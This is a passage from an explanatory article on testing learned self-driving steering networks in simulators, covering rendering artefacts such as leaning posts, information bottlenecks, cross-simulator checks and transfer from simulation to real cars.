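NVIDIA's simpler simulator can create such a cue because it treats everything below the horizon as flat ground. If the camera is 1.5 m above the road and a post stands 10 m ahead, shifting the view sideways moves the bottom of the post by the right amount. But a point 0.75 m up the post appears where ground 20 m away would be, so the simulator moves it only half as far. This makes the post lean, and it leans more the further the car is from the recorded path.

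A network could learn to steer until the posts in the image were upright. That would work perfectly in the simulator, where posts lean when the car is out of position, but real posts are upright wherever the car is, so on a road the network would never correct its position. PilotNet was at risk of this because Bojarski and colleagues made many of its training images with the same method the simulator used. A good simulator score could not have ruled this out, but the road tests make it unlikely that PilotNet relied heavily on such flaws in the images.

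Goff and colleagues' remedy was to limit how much information the image-processing part could pass on, to about 700 bits per image. They did this by adding random noise to its output during training. A number whose signal is r times as strong as the noise can carry

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1+r)\ \text{bits}$$

so with r = 3 it carries 1 bit. The hope is that the network will spend its limited capacity on the road and lose the faint flaws. They don't report a version without the limit, so its effect is unknown. Noise can also hide the wrong thing, as it did when Pomerleau added it to ALVINN's images and covered up the lane markings.

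World models have flaws of their own. When Goff and colleagues ordered a sideways movement of 0.5 m, the generated images showed a smaller one. If a simulator understates a network's errors in this way, the network could look better at staying in its lane than it is.

One check is to change how the simulator makes its images while keeping the scene the same. Cao and colleagues tested a planner trained only on real images. The first score below measures how well it recognised roads, walkways and vehicles, and the second measures how well it planned.

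| Images | Recognition | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| Synthetic, same positions | 37.6 | 61.0 |
| Synthetic, new positions | 36.9 | 44.2 |

The synthetic images made recognition noticeably worse but hardly affected planning. Planning became much worse only when the car was in a new position, so most of that decline probably reflects a real weakness in the planner. This result may not hold for other simulators. *RECAST* (2026) found that the same planner's closed-loop results depended on how the simulator rendered the scene, and stressed the rendering of other vehicles.

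Another useful check is to repeat every route with the car starting at several distances from the middle of the lane and pointing in slightly different directions. A network trained only on the driver's path may do well from the middle and fail from 0.3 m to the side. The version of comma.ai's model trained on recordings did badly in such tests.

Comparing several networks in two simulators that make their images differently also helps. If the rankings were random, three networks would rank in the same order in both simulators one time in six, and four networks one time in 24. The matching order in RealEngine's first two tests is weaker evidence than these odds suggest, because both tests used the same scenes. Agreement also can't reveal a fault that both simulators miss. If neither reproduces the reflection of the dashboard in the windscreen, a network that depends on it could pass or fail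 in both.

### From the simulator to a real car

Skills learned in simulation can carry over to a real road. *Learning to Drive from Simulation without Real World Labels* (2018) describes a network that learned to steer from simulated examples while learning to translate between simulated and real images. The network had no human steering data from real roads, but it followed a real lane for 3 km between interventions.

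Both of comma.ai's simulator-trained versions also worked in real cars. Over about two months, a group of 500 openpilot users made more than 40,000 trips with each. The version trained on shifted images was in use for 48% of the distance, and the world-model version for 52%. These figures are a weak measure of driving quality because drivers chose when to switch the system on, and it controlled only the steering. Goff and colleagues report no such figures for the version trained only on recordings, so the largest difference in their simulated tests can't be checked against road results.

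Networks that drive better in simulation don't always drive better in the real world. In the racing experiments by Sun and colleagues, adding reinforcement learning greatly improved a cloned network on an unseen simulated track but made no difference on a real miniature car.

Properly measuring how well simulation agrees with road tests requires driving the same networks in both. Aich and colleagues compared real driving by miniature vehicles with errors on recordings, so their tests don't measure this agreement. *Cam2Sim* (2026) describes a more suitable design on a 450 m residential street in Munich with three bends and parked cars. A research vehicle drives the real street, and its driving system then drives a copy of the street in CARLA, first with CARLA's own images and then with more realistic ones made by Gaussian splatting.

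Using two simulated versions helps to explain why simulated and street results disagree. If a network fails only with CARLA's images, their appearance is the likely cause. If it fails in both simulated versions but not on the street, the simulated road layout or the model of the car's motion is a more likely cause. For a small network, a miniature car and a printed road mat would make the same comparison much cheaper, so an engineer could repeat it with several networks.
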